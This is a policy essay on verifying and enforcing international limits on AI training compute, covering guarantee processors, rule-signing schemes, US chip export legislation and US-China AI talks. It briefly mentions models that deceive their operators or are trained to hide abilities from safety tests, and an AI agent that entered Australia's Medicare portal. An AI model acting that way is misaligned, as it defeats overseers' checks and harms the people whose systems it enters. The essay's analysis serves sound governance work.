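In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centres. They expected verification to become possible after five years of serious effort. Governments would have to install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build a jointly verified facility for private checks.

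Scher and Thiergart also think most methods need years of research, but they are more hopeful about an early start because governments can often make up for missing technology by granting more access. According to MIRI, international inspectors could begin counting chips and setting up cameras almost immediately.

The two reports differ mainly in how much secrecy they expect governments to give up. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders badly want an agreement. Harack and his colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work without exposing it. They also assume that algorithms improve quickly and that spreading a training run over many sites costs little efficiency. If these assumptions are too pessimistic, verification might be ready sooner. A government that let inspectors in during the first month would have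 to trust them not to learn too much, and rivals have seldom been willing to do that.

None of these researchers thinks today's technology would reliably stop a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both the features inside chips and the devices outside them until engineers make substantial progress. MIRI says that indirect measurements, such as power use, are hard to make robust against cheating. Their agreement is weaker evidence because the papers share authors. Miles Brundage co-wrote the RAND and Oxford Martin papers, and Scher co-wrote the Oxford Martin and MIRI papers.

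Cost estimates are much vaguer. Harack and colleagues say only that some agreements would need major investments. The draft proposes only a target, that monitoring should cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Attaching a device to every chip would require millions of devices. Research has so far received very little money by comparison. Baker and his colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for guarantee processors in 2024, enough to buy about 140 H100s, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in 2025. They wrote in early 2025 that hardly anyone was working on most of the problems they listed, so the five years of serious effort may not have begun.

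By 2026, researchers were testing some of the parts:

- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for a gateway that records everything entering or leaving a group of AI chips. The working draft says that this kind of design still needs engineering tests and attempts to break it.
- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes up the sensor approach. It cites recordings of the current that Nvidia H200 chips draw during different kinds of work, including training hidden within what the operator had declared as serving users.
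- The engineering firm Amodo Design has compared kinds of network tap and run early experiments on proving that a computer's memory holds nothing undeclared.
- Two researchers, Hausenloy and Li, built an AI inspector that used readings such as power and temperature to distinguish training from serving users.

The UK AI Security Institute had already run a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined in which confidential computing kept safety tests private. The pilot is a small example of sub-goal 1B, and all the parties wanted it to work. The complete system in the draft is still a plan, and its author wants critics to look for flaws in the written design before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. A convincing prototype would have to survive months of attacks in a working data centre by people with a state's resources.

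### What would stay hidden

Small groups of chips are the most obvious gap. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have 100,000 in total, as many as the laboratory that could reach the cap in 29 days. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of this size might collectively carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor them too. Tracking chips from the factory would help, since it works however many buildings the chips end up in. If developers ever learned to train dangerous models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, only whistleblowers, interviews and spies would help much.

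Better algorithms would widen this gap. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, 10,000 chips could do in 36 days what used to take them 290. Such a gain might come from a few pages of mathematics that no sensor could detect. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't hold back a particular ability forever, but it can give governments time to understand new systems and prepare defences before the technology spreads. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production or large experiments on algorithms, though this would have considerable drawbacks.

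A finished model is also easy to copy. One with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training the model, and Baker and his colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even on a small scale. Scher and Thiergart would try to keep the most capable models inside a few secure data centres, where inspectors could monitor every copy, but this works only for models that nobody has already stolen or published.

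Inspectors may know exactly which model a rival is running without knowing what it can do. MIRI says AI abilities are growing faster than the methods for testing them. One reader of the draft pointed out that it considers dishonest governments but not deceptive models. If an approved model deceived its own operators, every hash would still match and every re-run would still succeed, because the data centre would have reported the computation truthfully.

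Weapons are even harder to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent even after five years of work. A drone moves around, its owner has good military reasons to keep its software secret, and new software could change its behaviour after an inspector has left. Inspectors might be able to check the data centres where an army trains its largest models, but many weapons could use models small enough to train without a data centre.

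## Detecting a violation or blocking it in the chip

Cameras, network taps and inspectors make it more likely that a violation is detected, but they don't stop a rival's chips from running whatever their owner wants. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain how a guarantee processor, the secure device beside an AI chip, could report a forbidden computation or block it, depending on how governments set up the device. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect that making it secure enough could take several years.

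### A lock with several keys

The guarantee processor and the AI chip share a sealed enclosure. If someone tampers with the enclosure, it erases the secret key that the processor uses to sign its reports, and it can also disable the chip.

Each chip does only a small part of a large training run, so the processors have to combine their records. Each one attaches a signed receipt to its results, recording how much computation went into them and which earlier results they built on. The next chip to work on those results adds its own computation to the total. If the next step would push the total over the cap, the processors block it. The same receipts can support a statement that a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without giving the exact figure.

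The rules are software, so the parties can change them. A guarantee processor installs new rules only if they carry the right digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. In the simplest arrangement, every major government or bloc in the agreement has to sign them. If a president ordered a laboratory to exceed the cap, the laboratory's chips would still enforce the cap.

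The United States has used a similar lock on nuclear weapons. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American weapons stationed in Europe, some of which allied forces would have fired in a war. American commanders controlled the codes, so an allied government that seized a weapon could not simply use it. But the United States also owned the weapons and built the locks, whereas a rule-enforcing agreement would require rivals to lock some of their own most valuable machines and share the keys with one another.

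### One forbidden run under two agreements

Suppose now that each of the laboratory's 100,000 H100 chips has a guarantee processor. The laboratory would reach the cap of 10²⁶ operations on day 29 and wants to carry on until day 87.

Under a verification-based agreement, the chips report but don't block. Suppose that every 30 days, the laboratory must send its government's rivals a signed statement that its chips have taken part in no run above the cap. A run passes the cap on day 29 and continues. On day 30, the chips won't sign a false statement, and the statement has to account for everything they could have computed, including during idle time. The laboratory can admit the violation, refuse to report, or claim that some chips have gone missing. Any of these would alarm the rivals, who would still have 57 days before the run ends.

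The rivals would probably respond by dropping the limits themselves. Fear of that response holds the agreement together, but if it fails to deter a violation, the agreement could collapse very fast. While the agreement lasts, countries keep building data centres that could do far larger training runs than the rules allow. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a country that started with 100,000 H100s has the equivalent of 1.6 million two years later. If the agreement ended then, the country could immediately begin a run that would pass the old cap in less than two days. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Aarne and Petrie, warns of a rapid and dangerous race to exploit this idle capacity.

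Under a rule-enforcing agreement, the processors stop the run on day 29. The laboratory keeps a legal model but can't train it further. Its government can ask the other parties to sign a looser rule, or it can make new chips without guarantee processors. No country currently has every stage of advanced chip production at home, so making new chips would take a long time and give rivals a chance to react. Smuggling stolen chips abroad wouldn't evade the rules either, because their processors would still block a prohibited run.

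### What a secret escape is worth

Now suppose that the laboratory's government has secretly found a way to defeat the guarantee processors on its own chips. The run continues past day 29, the processors report no violation, and nobody notices until a spy exposes the project on day 60.

The same flaw would let the government cheat under either agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, its rivals can respond on day 60 by starting their own large training runs that same day. Under a rule-enforcing agreement, however, their chips still obey the cap, and if changing the cap requires everyone's signature, they need the violator's. Without it, they would have to find their own way around the cap while the violator pulls ahead.

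| Event | Verification-based agreement | Rule-enforcing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory openly exceeds the cap | The run continues, but rivals soon know | The chips stop the run |
| A government openly leaves | Everyone can race at once with existing chips | The government needs new chips before it can race |
| A government secretly defeats the processors | Rivals can race as soon as they find out | Rivals stay bound after they find out |
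| Smugglers obtain chips | The chips run anything | The chips still obey the rules |

For this reason, Aarne and Petrie judge that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, as long as it deals with the dangers that led governments to sign it. In their model, an agreement fails when a violator's chance of winning the resulting race gets too high, and being the only country with unlocked chips could make that chance very high. The chance depends on the flaw that lets a government unlock its chips. If each chip required slow physical work, the government would unlock them gradually and in small numbers, while a software flaw might let it unlock a huge number at once.

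They reached this verdict by comparing the two agreements after someone has escaped, but a rule-enforcing agreement may make escape much less likely. With the values used earlier (winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe), escaping is worth 1.28 to a government that would then have a 95% chance of winning, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. Suppose that a failed attempt is always discovered and starts an even race, worth 0.675. The government should then attempt an escape only if it is at least 53% sure of succeeding. But if it can first test methods without anyone noticing the failures, it has little reason not to look for one that works.

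Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance that if one of them is suspected of a violation, the others may unlock their own chips without its signature. That would also weaken the lock, since a group of governments could falsely accuse another in order to unlock their chips.

Petrie and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which owners bind their chips to a rule for a fixed time and can't release them early. Two governments might each bind their chips for six months and promise to renew two months before the end. If one failed to renew, the other would have two months' warning. To avoid having to trust each other at the start, they could take turns, each binding a small share of its chips and waiting for the other to follow.

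### When finding out is too late

The judgement in favour of verification is hard to reconcile with Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse's claim that a regime must prevent violations as well as deter them. Ammann, Aarne and Petrie all helped to design the guarantee processor, so its designers disagree about how best to use it.

Aarne and Petrie accept that verification would not be enough if a brief violation could do catastrophic damage or give one side a decisive advantage. They think this is implausible at present because guarantee processors could report almost in real time, so a violator would have to finish within hours. They seem to be right about a cap on training. The run in the example needs another 58 days after it passes the cap, and the laboratory would still have to turn its model into military or economic power.

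Other rules leave much less time. A fast connection between servers could carry a finished two-terabyte model out of a data centre in 20 seconds. If the rule is that a dangerous model must stay on approved chips, a report after someone has copied it is nearly useless. Prevention has a clear advantage here, because the guarantee processor could encrypt the model before it leaves so that only approved chips could read it.

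Prevention also matters more when the threat of retaliation wouldn't deter the violator. A terrorist group with stolen chips has no training programme to lose, and a laboratory that accidentally loses control of its AI never decided to break a rule. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse make a good case for prevention in these situations. Their case is weaker for rivalry between great powers, where the violator has a lot to lose and could get around an imperfect lock while everyone else remains restricted by it.

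Governments can choose detection for some rules and blocking for others. For example, chips could block unapproved copying of models but only report the size of training runs. Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar mixture, in which chips would block the training of especially dangerous models and developers would share verifiable test results for other powerful ones.

### Who signs the rules

If every party has to sign a new rule, none of them can use the system against another. But this requirement also lets the government least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are, and it makes agreement harder as the group grows. If each party is independently 80% likely to accept an urgent new rule, three parties will all accept it about half the time, and five only about a third.

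Voting would be quicker. Suppose the parties share ten votes and a rule needs seven. If a government has three votes, the other seven could pass a rule that slows down the type of chip it mainly uses. It needs four votes to block such a rule. (Aarne and Petrie say that blocking a rule that k out of n votes can pass takes n − k votes, but it takes n − k + 1.) The United States and China would probably both demand four votes, which would give each of them a veto anyway.

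The rules also need an expiry date, because otherwise an owner could ignore a stricter version and keep the old one. A clock in the guarantee processor counts down, and if the owner hasn't installed a new version in time, the chip stops working. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix mistakes quickly, and later ones three months.

Expiry creates a hold-up problem. If one government refuses to sign the next version, every AI data centre covered by the agreement could stop running within three months, so that government could demand almost anything for its signature. It would have even more to gain if it had secretly unlocked its own chips, because it could shut down its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

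One remedy is to let fewer parties extend the existing rules than it takes to change them. The table shows what happens with three parties.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can shut down the chips by refusing | Who can secretly keep the old rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | Only all three together |

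No number of required signatures prevents both secret extensions and threats of a shutdown. If one signature is enough, a government could publicly agree to a stricter cap and then secretly extend the looser one for some of its own data centres. If two are required, two governments could threaten the third with a shutdown.

Chips could report which version of the rules they are running, but a government might claim that some chips were lost and couldn't report. The signing keys could also be kept inside guarantee processors that number every signature and block approval of two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. They also mention the view that a veto over all frontier AI development might be good, since everyone would bear the risks. Such a veto would be easier to accept if it stopped research without shutting down the AI that hospitals and power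 companies already use.

Chips could be guaranteed a minimum of permitted computing. When a chip's rules expired, it would fall back on a basic set of rules that nobody could take away. These might let it run any program as part of a small group of chips with a slow connection to the outside. A group of 1,000 H100s would be fairly safe under the cap in the example, since it would take eight years to reach it. The basic rules might also let the chip keep running particular models that the parties had approved as safe.

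Petrie and colleagues compare this minimum to a bill of rights. It protects users from a government that wants to censor them and makes the hold-up problem less serious. But because nobody can take these rights away, the parties couldn't reliably make owners install a fix if a loophole turned up in the basic rules or an approved model later proved dangerous. The designers doubt that early versions of the device could include such a minimum.

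The parties could also agree that the rules may only become looser. Engineers could achieve this by making updates optional, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. Nobody would have to worry that a future government might add restrictions. This approach might suit a world that had just suffered a serious AI accident, where governments could begin by banning nearly all large computations and then permit those they found to be safe.

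But algorithms keep improving, so a cap that was strict enough in the first year might be far too high by the fifth, and the parties would have given up the power to lower it. They also couldn't force owners to fix a security flaw.

### Rules that a chip cannot check

A guarantee processor can count operations but can't detect why someone wants an answer. If a bank and a criminal both ask a model to look for weaknesses in the bank's computer system, the chip does the same calculations for each, and the harm depends on what they do with the results.

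| Rule | Could the chip check it? |
|---|---|
| No training run above a set number of operations | Yes, by adding up receipts |
| The model stays on approved chips | Yes, by encrypting it for those chips |
| The model must pass a safety test before training continues | In part, because a developer might have trained it to hide its abilities |
| No help with cyberattacks | No, if defenders need the same help |
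| No military use | Rarely, because much military computing looks like civilian computing |

Even a chip inside a drone might not detect that it was in a drone, let alone whether the drone was delivering parcels or dropping bombs.

Safety is also hard to define because a rule for a chip has to be a program that takes technical facts and returns a yes or a no, and researchers don't yet know which technical facts make an advanced model dangerous. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a rule could require developers to spend a certain amount of computation on supervising each model while people use it. A chip could check the amount of computation but not the quality of the supervision, although the rule would at least remove the temptation to save money by skipping supervision.

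A chip also can't detect anything outside its own system, such as what happens to an answer after it leaves or whether someone has combined several small models into a larger one elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues therefore expect governments to need spies, inspections and whistleblowers alongside the chips. They concede that these simpler methods might make guarantee processors unnecessary if rivals trusted one another enough to accept less secure or less private checks.

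The six-step case for technical assurance is therefore strongest for a narrow group of rules about the size of training runs and the movement of models. A treaty banning the malicious use of AI would still depend mainly on punishment after the fact, whatever controls its signatories built into their chips.

### Power over other people's chips

Whoever writes the rules for the world's AI chips could use those rules for other purposes. A government could block models that criticised it or slow down a foreign competitor. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system of this kind would have significant potential for abuse.

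The danger is greatest when an authority can single out particular owners. A guarantee processor could require an operating licence, a signed permission that expires after a set time. If the authority declined to renew it, the chip would stop working. Licences work better than a remote off-switch because an owner who can intercept a shutdown order still can't forge a licence. They would be useful if chips went missing, since governments could let the licences lapse and show their rivals that they had issued no new ones. But a government could also use them to disable chips owned by a newspaper or an opposition party.

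Aarne and Petrie would let chips run with a licence from any one of several major states, so an owner would lose access only if all of them refused. They would also keep these controls off phones and personal computers, and require broad consent for every rule. These protections work best when the governments have different interests. The US and Chinese governments would be unlikely to help each other silence critics, but they might readily agree on a rule that kept smaller countries and new companies out of the market.

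A system that only verifies gives governments much less power. Owners would know what their chips were reporting and could refuse, for example if the request was illegal. They might face sanctions for refusing, but their computers would keep working. This is a second argument for verification-based agreements, and it doesn't depend on estimating who would win a race.

### Congress, Nvidia and the H20

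The United States is already close to requiring a modest form of this technology in exported chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. One investigation had found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months.

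The original *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) required exported chips to have a mechanism for checking their location. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The bill then told officials to consider what else to add. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the additions could include checks on what a chip was computing, or a kill switch. Its main objection is that a mechanism meant for the government could give hackers a new way in.

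China's internet regulator raised a similar concern in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain what it called back-door security risks in the H20. Nvidia had designed this less powerful chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

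Congress had not passed the bill at that point, and has still not enacted it. The proposal alone was enough to make a Chinese regulator question chips already on sale. (The regulator may have had other motives, since China was also encouraging its companies to buy Chinese chips.)

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a location check would be neither a back door nor a kill switch, because the chip's owner would control the software and the chip would keep working wherever it was. It quotes Nvidia's statement that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." This is a good defence of location checks, but it doesn't extend to a guarantee processor that enforces an agreement's cap. That processor has to be able to stop the chip against its owner's wishes, which the Action Fund promises a location check would never do.

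The bill became milder as it moved through Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and let the commerce secretary waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness.

Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that regular visits to count the chips in a data centre could satisfy the committee's text. She adds that owners could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit. The text gave officials a year to require the first mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original. Better mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill became law.

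The measure would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two others on exports to China. By November, the Trump administration had discussed the three measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to put the measures in the final text. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

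Nvidia has changed its position too. An industry group it belongs to had said that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that it was technically doable, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America (2026). Around the time of the December hearing, Nvidia announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where the chips are. This makes Nvidia's earlier distinction harder to maintain, because customers only partly control software they must install for a foreign government's auditors.

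The H20 itself matters less now. The Trump administration later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200 to Chinese customers, but Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling those as well and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

The American experience offers only limited support for guarantee processors. Export controls may help to pay for secure hardware, as Petrie and colleagues hoped, and a unanimous committee vote suggests that politicians will accept some monitoring of chips. But these politicians were regulating chips in other countries and haven't agreed to let China check American ones. Even for exports, the committee chose not to require a mechanism that could block anything.

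### A processor that both sides could trust

One reader of the article by Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse asked, "If you were Xi, would you accept this solution?" Xi would surely refuse if an American company made every guarantee processor.

The designers first propose publishing everything, so that experts from any country could check the plans and software for hidden access. Published plans don't prove that a factory followed them, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing the plans with physical scans of randomly selected chips. It also recommends keeping the processor and the enclosure separate, so that different parties could make them.

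Openness may not be enough, because a subtle weakness can look like an ordinary design choice. Critics have long suspected the National Security Agency of putting such weaknesses into two US encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, although outsiders could study both. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rivals design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice to one another. An engineer who couldn't explain an odd decision would attract suspicion. This matters most for the enclosure, because a physical barrier, unlike some software, can't be mathematically proven secure.

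If the rival blocs couldn't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Everything would pass through both, and the chip would lock if they disagreed. An American back door would be useless unless the Chinese processor had a matching one. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they didn't think the blocs were conspiring. The blocs would still need to protect the part that compared the two processors, perhaps by putting it inside two nested enclosures, one built by each bloc. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this raises the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the hardware's cost, which they think governments could bear.

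Duplicate processors are much better at preventing one bloc from secretly giving permission than from secretly shutting chips down. If the chip locks whenever the two processors disagree, either bloc could stop its rival's chips by hiding a fault in its own processor that makes it give the wrong answer on a chosen day. A government might accept that risk for a few research centres, but it would be much less likely to accept it for the computers that run its banks, power grid or army.

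## Restraint without technical assurance

Governments would not have to trust a rival's processor if simpler measures could restrain AI developers. Six American companies have made a joint promise about safety, Illinois will require audits, and the American and Chinese governments have begun to talk. The United States might also stay far enough ahead to need no agreement, or rivals might threaten to wreck each other's most dangerous projects.

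### A promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind.) Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four commitments in the one-page document:

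1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and makes sure that they don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives the findings of both.

Nobody can enforce these commitments in court, although Trump called them "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six companies agreed with Trump's AI task force in early December to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee review their compliance by 31 January.

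The Accord relies on companies wanting to do what they have promised. They probably want to stop their agents from breaking into other people's systems, since no developer gains when its agents attack Hugging Face or an Australian health portal. But the Accord doesn't limit the size of the models a company trains or how fast it trains them, so the laboratory with the 87-day training run could keep all four commitments. Because the auditor reports to the company's board, a good audit does little to show a competitor that the company is being careful.

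Each company will also hire its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document provides for no common auditor or testing method. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. The AI companies have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards and could adopt this arrangement, but the Accord does not commit them to it.

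The Accord may gain some legal force indirectly. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), voluntary commitments like these can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court deciding whether a developer was negligent might then ask why it had no outside auditor. That would strengthen liability a little, but liability would still be poorly suited to harm that nobody can pay for.

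### An audit once a year

Illinois SB 315 requires large AI developers to have annual audits from 2028, so they can't quietly drop them. Auditors who can read internal records and question staff have a good chance of finding out that a company skipped a safety test or left an incident out of its reports.

Auditors are much less likely to catch a violation in time to stop it. Suppose Illinois also had the compute cap from the earlier example, and the audit was equally likely to fall on any day of the year. The illegal part of the laboratory's run lasts 58 days, so auditors have a 16% chance (58 in 365) of arriving while it is under way. Otherwise they arrive, on average, five months after it has ended. A laboratory that knew the audit date could start its run just after the auditors left and have the finished model for nine months before they came back.

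Monthly audits would always fall within the 58 days. But an auditor who relies on the company's records would miss training on chips that the records leave out, and could confirm that a company ran its safety tests without knowing whether the tests were any good. Illinois also can't send auditors into a Chinese laboratory or a secret American military programme, and Congress could override the state's law with a weaker national one.

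### Talking to Beijing

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives both governments' accounts, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

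But the governments seem to want different things from the talks. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, as warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A commentary account linked to Chinese state television, republished in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, set out more ambitious aims. It called for a shared scale for grading risks, and rules on which incidents each government must report, how quickly, and what follows if it doesn't. It also called for more countries to have a say, which is close to what Kratsios ruled out.

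The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Australia learned only after 84 days that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have discovered the intrusion long before Washington knew enough to explain it.

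Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, the caller would need evidence the other side could check, such as the agent's own records.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent described a more definite agreement on military AI, but in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers first to "any military decisions" and later only to a "major military operation". The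 narrower wording might let a drone choose its own targets once a commander had approved the mission.

Even the broader version may not restrain much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in an interview with VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within two seconds would technically be involved in every decision, and no foreign inspector would be there to see how quickly the approvals were given.

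The officials' own dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have announced a definition of an incident since then. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military agreement would work.

An incident channel could still prevent a misunderstanding from starting a war, which would justify the effort. But it carries only what each government decides to tell the other, and a government secretly training a forbidden model would not disclose it.

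### Staying far enough ahead

An agreement might be unnecessary if no rival could catch up. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart accept that strong export controls on chips and very strong security around models might preserve the American lead. The US government could then restrain its own companies by law, at least in the short term, without fearing that a foreign developer would build the dangerous system first.

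The size of the lead depends on what one measures. Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in chips. But Finke puts the gap in AI development at only about seven months, and Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chinese developers can make up for worse chips with better algorithms, and can learn from published research and American models that anyone can use.

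If the United States stopped AI development while China continued at the same pace, a seven-month lead would last seven months. If the United States slowed to half speed instead, the lead would last 14 months, but American developers would make seven months' worth of progress in that time, so they would still gain only seven extra months for safety work. Even in Gan's more favorable model, a six-month lead lasts only a year, far short of the five-year pause in Plan A.

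The United States could try to lengthen its lead by tightening its chip controls, which have had large gaps. Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department moved to restrict this only in November 2026. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the week before, Bessent had publicly faulted the department for failing to blacklist Megaspeed International, a company linked to an executive under investigation for possible chip smuggling. The controls also encourage China to develop its own versions of the chips it can't buy. Bessent thinks China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is trying to make its own.

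Theft could end the lead much faster. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, describes 38 ways someone might steal the numbers that make up a trained model. The report's highest security level is meant to withstand the best-equipped states, and developers would need government help to reach it. China would still need chips to run a stolen model, so export controls would limit how widely it could use one, but its best model would no longer be seven months behind.

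The American government also has to want to use its lead to be cautious. Bessent regards the lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump has promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. A government with those views has no obvious reason to slow down, however large its lead.

Export controls can support an agreement even if they can't replace one. Scher and Thiergart point out that if fewer countries have large numbers of AI chips, fewer governments have to accept inspectors. China might see the controls differently, since it would be signing an agreement with a country that was trying to keep it behind.

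### Threatening to sabotage a rival

An American lead long enough to make an agreement unnecessary would alarm Beijing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. If every major power expects this, each should be deterred from making such a bid. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and says it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

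They are most worried about a project in which AI systems take over AI research and design their own successors. If this made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A rival could begin by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training data or recruit an insider to do so. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's chips or power supply with malicious software, and finally bomb the data centre. They want governments to make these steps clear to one another beforehand, and large data centres to be built far from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

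For sabotage to stop a project, the rival has to discover the project in time, dare to attack and succeed. Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of daring to attack and an 80% chance of succeeding if it does. Suppose also that, for the state considering a bid, restraint is worth 1, an uninterrupted project 1.35 (a prize of 1.5 with a 10% chance of catastrophe) and a sabotaged project 0.5. The prize and the risk of catastrophe come from Aarne and Petrie, and the other numbers are invented.

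| Chance of timely discovery | Chance that sabotage stops the project | Average value of the bid |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 0.91 |
| 60% | 38% | 1.02 |
| 40% | 26% | 1.13 |

The threat deters the bid only in the first row. The bid also has to be discovered early, because sabotage works on equipment and unfinished training runs. Once the developer has copied a finished model to a dozen hidden sites, bombing the data centre that trained it achieves little.

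Critics doubt that governments would see enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this argument. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many American observers in January 2025 when its R1 model came close to the best American systems on limited hardware. Satellite images can show buildings and power lines, but not whether a laboratory has found a much better algorithm. There is also no clear point at which using AI to help with research becomes the kind of project that justifies an attack.

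Poor visibility also leads to attacks on innocent countries. In the earlier power line example, strong evidence raised an official's estimate of the probability that a rival was cheating from 2% to 17%. A government that attacked on that evidence would have an 83% chance of hitting a country that had broken no rule.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (RAND, 2025) questions whether MAIM would bring stability. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first against a project that has not yet hurt anyone, in a country that may have nuclear weapons. A rival might reasonably decide not to attack. If the chance that it attacks is 50% instead of 80%, the bid in the example is worth 1.01, slightly more than restraint, even if discovery is certain.

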